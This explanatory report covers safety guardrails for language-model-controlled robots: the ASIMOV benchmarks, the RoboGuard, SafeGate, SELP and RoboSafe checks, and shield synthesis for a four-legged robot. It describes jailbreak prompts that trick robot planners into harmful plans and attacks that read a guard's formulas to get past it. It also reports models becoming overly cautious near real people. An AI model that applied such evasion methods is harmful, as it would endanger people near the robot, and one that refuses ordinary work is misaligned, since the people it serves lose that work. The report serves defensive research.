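| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

A high score on the first test shows that the model usually obeys the limits in its instructions, whether or not those limits are correct. The arm in the earlier worked example could hold a 2 kg pan at 0.45 metres from the shoulder but not at 0.65 metres, so a model that always obeyed a 2 kg load limit could still overload the arm.

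ASIMOV-Agentic, which came out with Gemini Robotics 2, tests how the planner uses its tools. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes four abilities. The planner should refuse tasks that break operating limits, and trigger an intervention such as a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are infeasible or too unlike its training. It should also ask a person for help if an instruction or scene is unclear. The launch announcement gives no scores for these abilities and refers readers to a separate safety report.

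The third ability is especially important with a learned body model. When nobody has written down what the body can do, the planner needs another way to predict when the VLA will fail. It would have to predict, for example, that the SharpaWave hand is good at unscrewing a bulb but poor at screwing one in. That prediction could become wrong with a different hand, even if the planner had not changed.

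In November 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a robot's AI model into dangerous actions. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that ER 2 resisted 73.5% of the attempts, while kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports 82%. Both report that the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted more than 98%. By either account, a model that almost always follows its safety instructions in ordinary use can fail much more often when someone tries to get around them.

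### Stopping when a person is near

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. ER 2 scored 93.0% on the proximity test, so it was wrong in 7% of cases. The published score does not separate false alarms, which interrupt the work, from failures to detect a person, which could lead to injury.

Another difficulty is that Google's streaming service for developers accepts only one camera image per second, as Utomo notes. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres between images, more than the 1 metre used in the test. Google's own robots may have a faster connection, but a developer relying on this service could receive the warning after the person had reached the robot.

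Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a safety page from the time of Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes the models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated stop needs evidence that the whole chain from sensor to brake is reliable, and a benchmark of a model's judgement can't provide that evidence. The page also warns that Google has not tested the models on every make of robot, and it makes users responsible for operating them safely.

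The newer documents are also cautious. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, which includes settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this could rule out using ER 2 on a humanoid that works close to people, where its proximity stop seems most useful.

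For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind tracked collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions on robot bodies that the model card does not name. Most of this work used stationary two-armed robots, so the card puts the risks of moving bases and whole-body control outside the model's scope. It recommends using the model with a planner such as ER 2 to judge the meaning of a task, conventional controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms designed for the specific hardware.

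### Does the safety evidence move too?

Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, argues that a model's weights can be moved to a new body in an afternoon, but the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, does not transfer with them. Reichwein has a commercial interest in this conclusion as the founder of AI², a company with nine provisional patents. The essay predicts that whoever controls the means of qualifying robots will set the terms for everyone else.

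The argument draws on industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers qualify a specific configuration of motors, sensors and surroundings. Fitting a different hand changes the forces it can exert and the places where it could pinch a person, so the guards and the timing of the emergency stop may have to change too. Google's single checkpoint controlled three combinations of body and hand, so by this reasoning it needs three separate analyses. Faster adaptation then makes the problem worse, because developers can create new combinations faster than anyone can qualify them.

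Reichwein names evidence that would count against the argument, such as a year of published incident data from uncontrolled places showing that failures stay within safe bounds when the robot's body changes. A higher benchmark score would not count against it, because the score measures how often the robot succeeds rather than how badly it can fail.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) supports a milder version of this claim. It is a research roadmap from Grid Robotics, which has less at stake in the qualification business. The roadmap separates a robot's layers by how directly they depend on its body. The fast controller has to account for the robot's own dynamics, and skills depend on the body's movements and sensor readings. A strategy such as looking in the drawer before the cabinet can move to another robot, but only if that robot can reach and see into both.

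*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) offers more direct evidence that safety results can fail to carry over. It tested six general-purpose AI models, including Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini Robotics 2, as controllers of a robot arm on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some models worked smoothly around people in simulation but became overly cautious when people stood near the real robot. Both settings used a single arm with a two-fingered gripper, so the models' behaviour changed even though the type of body did not. Excess caution is a less dangerous error, but the simulated tests did not predict it and might also fail to predict a dangerous one.

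A software change can also invalidate earlier evidence. ER 2 scored about twice as high as ER 1.6 on both safety tests, only months after ER 1.6 appeared. Although this was an improvement, it shows that one version's score is a poor guide to the next version's. Google DeepMind has since moved on to *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which it presents as able to control any type of robot. According to UA.News, Apollo 2 humanoids running it handled car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Anyone who had qualified Apollo 2 with the earlier model would have to decide which findings still applied, even though the hardware was the same.

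### What could carry over, and what could not

Reichwein's claim that the safety case "does not move at all" goes too far, because some hazards have little to do with the robot's body. In one run recorded by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, which would have been a mistake with any arm. If tests show that a planner reliably refuses such a task, it makes sense to count that evidence for a second robot, provided that the planner's version and instructions stay the same and the new cameras show the scene about as well. Repeating a sample of the tests on the new robot could check this.

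Evidence that a planner obeys stated limits could carry over in the same way, but someone has to measure the limits themselves again, including what the new arm can hold and at what distance. Judgements of feasibility also need new tests, because they depend on what the VLA can do with this body.

The model's ability to recognise a person in an image may well transfer to a new body, but a camera on a humanoid's head has different blind spots from one above a workbench. Stopping time and distance have to be measured again, as do collision rates, contact forces and pinch points. The robot's behaviour after it stops also needs a new assessment, because a humanoid has to keep its balance, while a pair of arms bolted to a table can stay still.

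For a given task, this division can be written as a simple bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(unsafe plan) + P(harm while carrying out a safe plan).

Earlier tests can help estimate the first term if the planner behaves the same way with the new robot. The second term needs measurements on the new body. Engineers can reuse their test scenarios and hazard lists, and can do much of the work with dummies and force sensors before anyone stands near the robot.

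The number of trials can still be large. If a robot completes *n* independent and realistic trials without causing harm, the upper limit on its true rate of harm, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After Zhu and colleagues added safety checks to their robots, four of the six models caused no harm on the physical arm. Each model ran each of the 13 tasks only once, so a true harm rate as high as 21% would still be compatible with that result. Developers can often adapt On-Device 2 to a new body with fewer than 200 examples, but 200 harmless trials would only lower that upper limit to about 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless trials.

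## RoboGuard's check of a plan before it runs

A separate check between the planner and the robot can lower the first term in that bound, the chance of an unsafe plan. RoboGuard is such a check for robots whose planner is a language model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, mainly as a defence against people who try to trick a planner into doing harm.

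RoboGuard works in two stages. A second language model turns general safety rules into precise formulas for the robot's surroundings, and a conventional algorithm then checks the proposed plan against those formulas. The first stage needs a language model because ordinary code can't work out what "do not harm people" requires in a particular corridor, though it can check a long plan against a formula without making mistakes.

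### From a rule in English to a formula

Before the robot starts work, developers give RoboGuard a list of the robot's commands and a set of safety rules in English. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives a map that the robot's software keeps updating. The map is a network of regions the robot can drive to and objects it has recognised. Links show which regions connect and which region the robot can reach each object from.

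The second language model reads all this, reasons about one rule at a time and writes the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the root-of-trust model and isolate it from the user's instruction, so someone trying to manipulate the planner has no direct way to prompt the trusted model.

The formulas use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→):

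- G *p*: *p* is true at every step.
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step.
- X *p*: *p* is true at the next step.

In RoboGuard, the basic statements are commands applied to items on the map, such as goto(doorway_1). One published example concerns a robot that should not block a doorway:

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)).

The formula requires that whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it does something else at some later step. According to the trusted model's written reasoning, the robot should leave immediately, but F only requires it to leave eventually. The formula also checks for the command goto(doorway_1), not the robot's position. If the robot stays in the doorway and inspects a box, the current command is no longer goto(doorway_1), so the requirement is met even though the robot hasn't left.

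A better translation of "never stop in a doorway" would be

G(goto(doorway_1) → X(goto(corridor_1) ∨ goto(storeroom_1))).

Now the very next command has to take the robot to the region on one side of the doorway or the other.

### A four-step plan

Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot in the lobby to look at a box in the storeroom and then wait in the corridor. The planner decides that the robot can see the box well enough from the doorway.

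To check the plan, software converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the commands in order and tracks what the rule still requires. As an illustration, the table traces both versions of the rule through the plan and shows the smallest repair in the last column.

| Step | Planner's command | Published rule | Stricter rule | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(corridor_1) | Nothing pending | Nothing pending | goto(corridor_1) |
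| 2 | goto(doorway_1) | Must leave eventually | Must leave at next step | goto(storeroom_1) |
| 3 | inspect(box_1) | Counts as having left | Broken | inspect(box_1) |
| 4 | goto(corridor_1) | Nothing pending | Broken | goto(corridor_1) |

The plan passes the published rule even though the robot blocks the doorway while it inspects the box, because that rule only rejects plans that end with the robot in the doorway. Under the stricter rule, the plan fails at step 3, but the repair changes step 2, so the robot drives through the doorway and inspects the box from inside the storeroom.

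### All or nothing

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the second stage as control synthesis, which constructs behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted. They adapted it from a method for robots with many requirements, which drops the lower-priority ones when requirements conflict. RoboGuard has only two requirements, the safety formulas and the proposed plan. The robot carries out the whole plan if it is compatible with the formulas. Otherwise, the algorithm drops the plan and keeps only the formulas. It would therefore not make the one-step repair in the table, and nobody would look at the box until the planner proposed another plan.

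Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard on 97 long instructions in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. Most of the instructions mix harmless tasks with one harmful one, such as putting an oven mitt on the counter and leaving the oven on with its door open. The right response is to move the mitt and leave the oven off. RoboGuard handled 16.49% of the instructions correctly. It let the harmful part through in 9.28%, and in the other failures it usually blocked harmless work or left it unfinished. Their own system, RuleGraph, identifies the harmless parts and makes a new plan for them. It handled 83.51% of the instructions correctly and let no harmful part through.

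### Tests of RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The Jackal had mapping software and a planner that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. To produce harmful plans, such as plans to hurt people or block emergency exits, the researchers used a program that rewords an instruction until the planner complies.

RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, according to *Physical AI*. The first version of the RoboGuard paper, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), reports a drop from 92% to below 2.5%, while the journal version, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), reports a drop to below 3%. Both versions report that RoboGuard does not reduce performance on safe plans, and that it works much better if the trusted model reasons step by step before it writes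 a formula.

Taheri and colleagues repeated the test with 70 harmful behaviours from RoboGuard's benchmark. The unprotected planner produced a harmful plan for 69 of them, and RoboGuard let 4 through (5.71%). With a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in place of GPT-4o, RoboGuard let 7 through (10%). Four failures in 70 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 14%. The original figure of 2.3% is within that range, but the repeat suggests it may be optimistic.

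Taheri and colleagues also tested a method without temporal logic, in which a language model judged each plan and sent it back for revision. This method let through 3 of the 70 harmful behaviours, compared with RoboGuard's 4. On the longer mixed instructions, however, it let through 14.43%, compared with RoboGuard's 9.28%. Temporal logic formulas may be more useful for long plans, but the samples are too small to be sure.

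RoboGuard adds a modest amount of computation. It needs one extra call to a language model to write the formulas for a scene, and the rest is conventional computation. Since the formulas don't depend on the user's instruction, the robot could reuse them for several plans until the map changes. But the automaton may grow quickly as rules are added. If each of ten rules needs two states, one automaton that tracks all ten can need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that planning with temporal logic was already computationally demanding before anyone added language models.

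### Checking earlier or later

RoboGuard checks a plan after it is finished, whereas *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, applies the rules while the planner is still writing. The system translates the user's constraints into LTL and uses an automaton to track the plan as it is written. Suppose the planner gives "go to A" a probability of 0.75, "go to B" 0.19 and "go to D" 0.04, but the user has said that B must come before A. The system sets the probability of A to zero and raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The planner then chooses again, so it never has to discard a whole plan.

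SELP's plans obeyed all the constraints in 95.2% of drone-navigation tasks and 93.6% of tasks with a tabletop arm, compared with 37.6% and 30.8% for GPT-4 alone. Planning took 6 to 8 seconds on average. But Wu and colleagues call a plan "safe" if it does what the user said, so SELP will also help carry out harmful requests.

SafeGate starts earlier, with the user's command. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. A language model lists the hazards that could arise from the task itself, the surroundings and the person receiving help, along with any important facts it doesn't know. The software matches each hazard to a library of templates that people have written. Fixed rules then choose one of three outcomes:

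- Reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented.
- Ask a person if important information is missing or the library has no template for the hazard.
- Otherwise, authorise the command together with a contract, which lists conditions that must hold throughout, conditions for particular actions and reasons to stop at once.

The command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" should lead to a question, because the bottle could contain water or bleach. If SafeGate authorises a command, it checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and again at each step.

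Obi and colleagues compared the first part of SafeGate with other systems on a benchmark of 230 commands:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |

RoboGuard did far worse on this benchmark than in its developers' tests, both at stopping harm and at allowing safe work. Part of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Obi and colleagues judged the systems on commands, but RoboGuard is designed to check plans, and many of the hazards came from missing information rather than a broken rule. Obi and colleagues also created both SafeGate's hazard templates and the benchmark, so the test may suit SafeGate unusually well.

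SafeGate did less well with ambiguous commands, asking for clarification on only 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone asked on 91.3%. *CATWAY* (2026) criticises gates of this type because their thresholds do not depend on how serious a mistake would be. An unnecessary question about the bottle wastes a few seconds, but handing someone bleach could do far more harm, and SafeGate's fixed rules do not account for that difference.

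*RoboSafe* (2025) checks actions while the robot is carrying out the task. Before each action, a vision-language model analyzes the scene, retrieves similar cases from a memory of safe and risky situations, and writes short executable tests. A test might block "turn on the microwave" if there is a fork inside. Other tests check what the robot has already done, for example to make sure that it turns off a stove within two steps of turning it on. One type, which the doorway rule needed, requires a response immediately after the action that triggers it.

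In a simulated household, RoboSafe cut the share of hazardous instructions that robots carried out from 84.11% to 4.78%, averaged over three planners. The robots completed 89% of safe tasks, down from about 96%. For long tasks with hazards that develop over time, only 36.67% of plans were safe, up from 10%. On a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped two staged tasks, one of which involved swinging a knife.

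### Mistakes in the guard itself

All four systems depend on a language model to interpret a rule, a command or a scene. If the planner can't be trusted because language models make mistakes, the same doubt applies to the guard.

Ravichandran and colleagues respond that RoboGuard limits where a mistake can enter. The trusted model is isolated from manipulative instructions, so tricking the planner does not automatically trick the guard. The second stage then applies the formulas exactly, however persuasive the plan sounds, but RoboGuard's guarantee depends on those formulas being correct.

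Taheri and colleagues found that every harmful plan RoboGuard let through came from a faulty formula. In the oven case, the trusted model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot from turning the oven off, so the second stage, working as designed, accepted a plan that left it on. In another case, the formulas required an object to end up where the attacker wanted it. It is hard to see how a model that never saw the instruction could have chosen that place, so the replication may not have fully isolated the trusted model from the instruction, as RoboGuard does.

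Isolation also doesn't stop an attacker from looking for gaps. When Taheri and colleagues let their attack program read the formulas and try again, successful attacks rose from 4 to 7 out of 70. The increase is small, and Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard held up well against attacks that adapt to it.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes two ways to reduce translation errors. One is to restrict the model to formulas that the checker can read, and the other is to ask a person for help when confidence in a translation is low. The first would not have caught the error in the oven formula, because the checker could read it.

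SELP chooses a translation by voting. It generates 20 paraphrases of a command and 10 formulas for each, groups the formulas that mean the same thing and keeps the largest group. This raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone tasks. If each of the 200 formulas had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the majority would almost never be wrong, so the remaining 2% are probably commands that the model repeatedly misreads in the same way. More votes would not help with those.

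*Physical AI* points out that even with perfect translation, RoboGuard would still depend on its rules and its map. If the mapping software labels the doorway as part of the corridor, the trusted model cannot write a formula about the doorway. It also writes no formula for a danger missing from the developers' rules, such as heat. *When the World Is the Test Suite* adds that an action may not have the effect that the check assumed. For example, the robot might receive goto(storeroom_1), find someone in its way and stop in the doorway.

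### The case for separate modules

Kim and colleagues argue in a February 2026 paper that no single safeguard can cover all these failures. They accept that training safe behaviour into the planner improves its typical behaviour, but object that this leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Gemini Robotics ER 2's results on ASIMOV-Jailbreak fit this objection. Kim and colleagues also argue that a single add-on, such as a decision gate or an action gate alone, would miss the dangers that only the other gate can catch.

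One proposal is a guardrail that every plan and command must pass through, with two kinds of separation. External modularity means the guardrail shares no parameters or training objective with the planner, and as little training data as possible. Internal modularity means dividing the guardrail into parts for different dangers, so developers can test or replace one part without retraining the others.

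By this standard, RoboGuard is only partly separate from the planner. The trusted model receives different information, but in Taheri and colleagues' tests GPT-4o served as both the trusted model and the planner. This matters because more unsafe plans get through when two checks tend to make the same errors. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, 1% of unsafe plans will get past both. If the second check misses half of the plans that got past the first, because the two models learned from similar data, 5% will get past both.

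Kim and colleagues did not test their proposal, but Taheri and colleagues' results offer some evidence for internal modularity. RuleGraph checks separately whether each part of an instruction is harmful, whether the overall goal is safe and whether the plan obeys each rule. It blocked all 70 attacks, even though a single model did all the checks. With 70 attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 4%.

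Whether a later check can catch an earlier one's mistake matters more than the number of checks. SafePlan, another system in the same tests, runs several checks in a row, but the later ones only compare the plan with a specification that nobody has checked for safety, so they don't catch errors that the first screening misses.

RoboGuard's developers now also recommend combining explicit rules for the planner, checks at several stages and training data that includes safety. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) quotes one of them, Hamed Hassani, as saying "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Zhu and colleagues have built a system with three checks, one before planning, one before each action and one at a chosen point partway through a skill. The last can catch a danger that only becomes visible once the robot has begun. But all three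 use the same decision model, so a hazard it doesn't recognise could pass every check.

More checks also take more time. Kim and colleagues suggest that if a large model is slow to judge a plan, the action gate should keep the robot moving cautiously until the model finishes. RoboGuard has no action gate. It checks goto(storeroom_1) as a single step, and nothing in its formulas would stop the robot from hitting someone on the way. Preventing that requires checks on the movement itself, such as shields computed in advance or limits on joint motion.

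## A computed shield for a four-legged robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes a shield that checks every movement command of a simulated four-legged robot, which takes instructions in ordinary language.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a movement command. The shield checks the command against the latest sensor readings, then passes it on or replaces it. The developers compute the shield before the robot starts work, so at run time it only looks up a table entry and, if the command is unsafe, calls a small function to replace it.

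### Commands and observations as bit patterns

The command format comes from an earlier system, *SayTap* (2023). Its language model describes a gait by listing which feet should be on the ground at each moment, and a separate learned controller turns that pattern into joint positions. Each moment takes four bits, one for each leg, in the order front left, front right, back left, back right. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, so the pattern alternates between 1001 and 0110.

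SafeTap uses 17 bits for a command and 20 bits for an observation:

| Command | Bits | Observation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain (flat, rocky, slippery or soft) | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
| Gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop) | 2 | Nearness of an obstacle | 4 |
| Speed, from 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
| Turn left or right | 1 | Battery level | 4 |
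| Crouch | 1 | External disturbance | 1 |
| Jump | 1 | | |

If 01 stands for a trot and 0 for a left turn, "trot slowly and turn left" could become 1001 0110 01 0011 0 0 0. The language model translates each instruction using a description of this layout and a few examples, and an ordinary program makes sure that every field is valid. Any instruction, even "Let's dance like a kangaroo", therefore produces a command in this format.

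### The rules

The rules use a version of linear temporal logic, the notation in RoboGuard's formulas, that also allows comparisons between numbers. Four of the published examples are:

- G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G(battery < 2 → jump = 0)
- G(disturbance = 1 → F gait = walk)

The last rule requires the robot to return to a walk after a disturbance but, like RoboGuard's doorway rule, sets no deadline. A galloping robot could always start walking later, so no finite test can show that it broke the rule. A deadline of 50 commands, or one second at SafeTap's rate, would make the rule testable.

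Other formulas describe the surroundings. One states that the slope reading changes by at most 2 from one step to the next, and the shield's guarantee depends on this assumption. The formula also has to account for wraparound in arithmetic on bit patterns. In five bits, 1 − 2 gives 31, so if the formula only limited the difference to 2, a slight levelling of the ground would count as a jump of 31.

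### From backup controllers to shields

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one is older than language models. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They developed it so that factories could replace control software without stopping work. A new controller runs the machinery, and a trusted safety controller can take over if the new one goes wrong. They demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could insert any bugs they liked into the new software without making the balancing worse than before.

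Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle. Simplex therefore requires proof only that the simple controller could still take over safely after a complex controller's command, not that the command itself is correct.

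*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise try dangerous actions. An algorithm works out the safe actions from the rules and a model of the surroundings, so nobody has to design a backup controller. One example in the paper is a 100-litre water tank. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since up to 6 more could arrive before the valve may close.

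A safeguard can intervene in several ways:

- **Blocking**: the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions, so its software must be able to accept such a list.
- **Replacing**: the shield substitutes a safe action for an unsafe choice, and the agent chooses again at the next step.
- **Handing over**: a backup controller takes charge, often for a whole manoeuvre.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Designers must also decide when such a system should return control. Some systems return it as soon as the machine is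 back in a safe state, while others wait for a further condition, such as a response from the pilot.

SafeTap replaces commands one at a time. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways to modify a learning agent's actions on a simulated pendulum and drone. They distinguished replacement, which can substitute any safe action, from projection, which picks the safe action closest to the original. All the methods kept the agent safe, and replacement gave the best average performance.

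### Working backwards from a stair edge

A shield has to intervene before an accident becomes unavoidable, which can be well before the accident itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The same thing can happen to a robot walking along a corridor divided into cells numbered 0 to 5, with a stair edge at cell 5. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per command. Each command changes the speed by at most 1, and the robot then moves forward at the new speed.

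Suppose the robot is in cell 2 at speed 1 and receives the command "accelerate". It would move to cell 4 at speed 2. A simple collision check would allow this because it only tests whether the next cell is the edge. But at the following step the robot can slow down only to speed 1, which takes it from cell 4 to the edge at cell 5, so the last chance to prevent the fall is in cell 2.

To find such cases, the algorithm starts from the forbidden states and works backwards:

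1. Mark every state at or beyond cell 5 as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state from which every command leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The first pass adds only cell 4 at speed 2. Cell 3 at speed 2 is still safe, because the robot can slow down, reach cell 4 at speed 1 and then stop. The second pass adds nothing, so the algorithm is finished. Of the 15 combinations of speed and cell before the edge, 14 are safe. The shield allows a command only if it leads to one of those 14:

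| Robot's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest next speed under the collision check | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest next speed under the shield | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shield and the collision check differ only in cell 2, where the shield blocks the robot from accelerating to speed 2. The collision check allows it, but the robot would then reach cell 4 with no permitted command left.

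So far nothing unexpected can happen. To include events outside the robot's control, the algorithm treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game. At each step the robot gives a command, and the opponent then picks the outcome from those that the model allows. Let *D*ₖ be the set of states marked as dangerous after *k* passes. The next set is

*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ {*s* : for every command *a*, some outcome *e* leads from *s* into *D*ₖ}.

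Suppose the floor is slippery, and a moving robot may slide one cell farther than intended. Cell 3 at speed 2 is now also dangerous, because slowing to speed 1 could still take the robot to cell 5. The shield can no longer allow speed 2 anywhere, since even from cell 0 a slide would take the robot to cell 3 at speed 2. It allows speed 1 only from cells 0 to 2. These limits don't depend on how often the robot slides, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst case.

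According to Könighofer and colleagues, the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph. If the robot's starting state is dangerous, no shield can guarantee safety, and the developers have to relax a rule or change the design.

### Why the computation is certain to finish

SafeTap's 17 command bits allow 131,072 patterns and its 20 observation bits allow 1,048,576, which makes about 137 billion combinations. The rules also require only a finite amount of information about past steps, so the number of states is finite. Each pass of the backward search either marks at least one new state or ends the search, so the search must eventually stop. If speed and slope could take any value, there would be infinitely many states, and the search might never end.

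A computation that is certain to finish may still take too long to be useful. In the worst case, its running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rules, and each additional bit doubles the number of patterns.

Rodríguez and Sánchez's program, ShieldBit, avoids listing all the patterns. It builds on *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), which extends shields to rules containing numerical comparisons. Often only the truth of each comparison matters. The rule about slippery ground has four cases, because the terrain is either slippery or not and the speed is either at most 3 or above 3. An existing tool, Z3, handles the numbers, and another, Strix, solves the resulting game.

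The solution may require only "a speed of at most 3", so the shield also needs a function that selects a specific command. In one of the paper's examples, the user tells the robot to gallop on slippery ground, and the shield makes it trot at a moderate speed. Rodríguez and Sánchez want corrections to preserve the user's intention where possible. But the function can return any safe command, not just the one closest to the original, and they do not measure how much the corrections differ from the original commands.

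### What the simulations found

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots: a light indoor model, a standard research model, a heavy carrier and one for rough ground. Each robot made 120 runs of 20 seconds in each set-up. The terrain changed about 50 times per run, far more often than on a normal walk. The table gives the total number of safety violations:

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
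|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, with explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Another instance of the language model writes the explanations, describing in plain words why a command was unsafe. In longer runs, the explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59%. They cannot replace the shield, because the planner still repeated some unsafe proposals.

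The zeros are good evidence that the software enforces its rules correctly, but weaker evidence that the rules are sufficient, because a shield will do well on a test that counts violations of the rules it enforces. A count of falls would be a more independent measure. In a separate test with strange or vague instructions, the unshielded robots had 104 "instability events", but the paper gives no matching figure for the shielded ones.

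The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average, less than 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds available. The paper does not report how long it took to compute the shield beforehand or how many rules the shield contained. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two much simpler problems, both small grid worlds, in 0.6 and 2 seconds.

The language model's average translation time, 3.58 milliseconds, is hard to believe for a new request to a model of this size, so perhaps the robot reused earlier translations. A slower model would not necessarily weaken the shield, which could keep checking the last command against new sensor readings while the robot waited for the next one.

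The intervention rate also seems too low to explain the drop in speed. In the test with strange instructions, the shield intervened 7.05% of the time, and the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. Even cutting the speed from 15 to 0 in 7.05% of the commands would have lowered the average by only about 1.1. The language model may have proposed slower movements after being corrected, or the rate may count something other than steps. In the longer runs, the shield averaged only 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps, or about 0.05%.

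### Where the guarantee ends

SafeTap's rules apply to the commanded speed, but a real robot has momentum. If the ground becomes slippery while the robot is moving at speed 12, the shield can command speed 3 within 20 milliseconds and satisfy the rule, although the body is still moving fast. None of the published rules limits how quickly the speed can change.

Adding such a limit would make the model more realistic, but it could make the shield very restrictive. If the speed could fall by only 1 per step, the robot could not exceed speed 4 on any surface, because the ground might turn slippery at the next step. Giving the robot ten steps (0.2 seconds) to slow down would raise that maximum to 13.

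The encoding also leaves out a lot of detail. Wet tiles and ice both count as "slippery", and the single bit for turning cannot distinguish left, right and straight ahead. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025), which Rodríguez and Sánchez co-wrote, argues that safety rules for real robots need to cover continuous quantities. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a coarse model's guarantee carries over to the real robot only if the model includes everything the robot might do. Developers can achieve this by rounding measurements towards the more dangerous value, for example by recording an obstacle as slightly nearer than it is, but the robot then has less room to move.

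A sensor error can make a correct shield fail. Suppose the robot in the corridor without slides is in cell 2 at speed 1, but its sensors place it in cell 1. The shield allows it to accelerate, and the robot can no longer avoid the stairs. If the error is never more than one cell, the shield can treat the robot as one cell closer to the edge than its sensors indicate. This margin does not help if a camera misidentifies ice as dry floor. The problem has not yet arisen for SafeTap, because all its tests were in simulation. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and the physics of foot contact among the difficulties in moving to a real robot.

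The surroundings may also break the model's assumptions. SafeTap's simulator changes the slope by at most 2 per step, as the example formula assumes, so the tests don't cover abrupt changes such as a kerb. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the robot, so the shield guarantees nothing after that point. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for these cases, such as braking or, for a drone, landing, but a sudden stop can make a walking robot fall.

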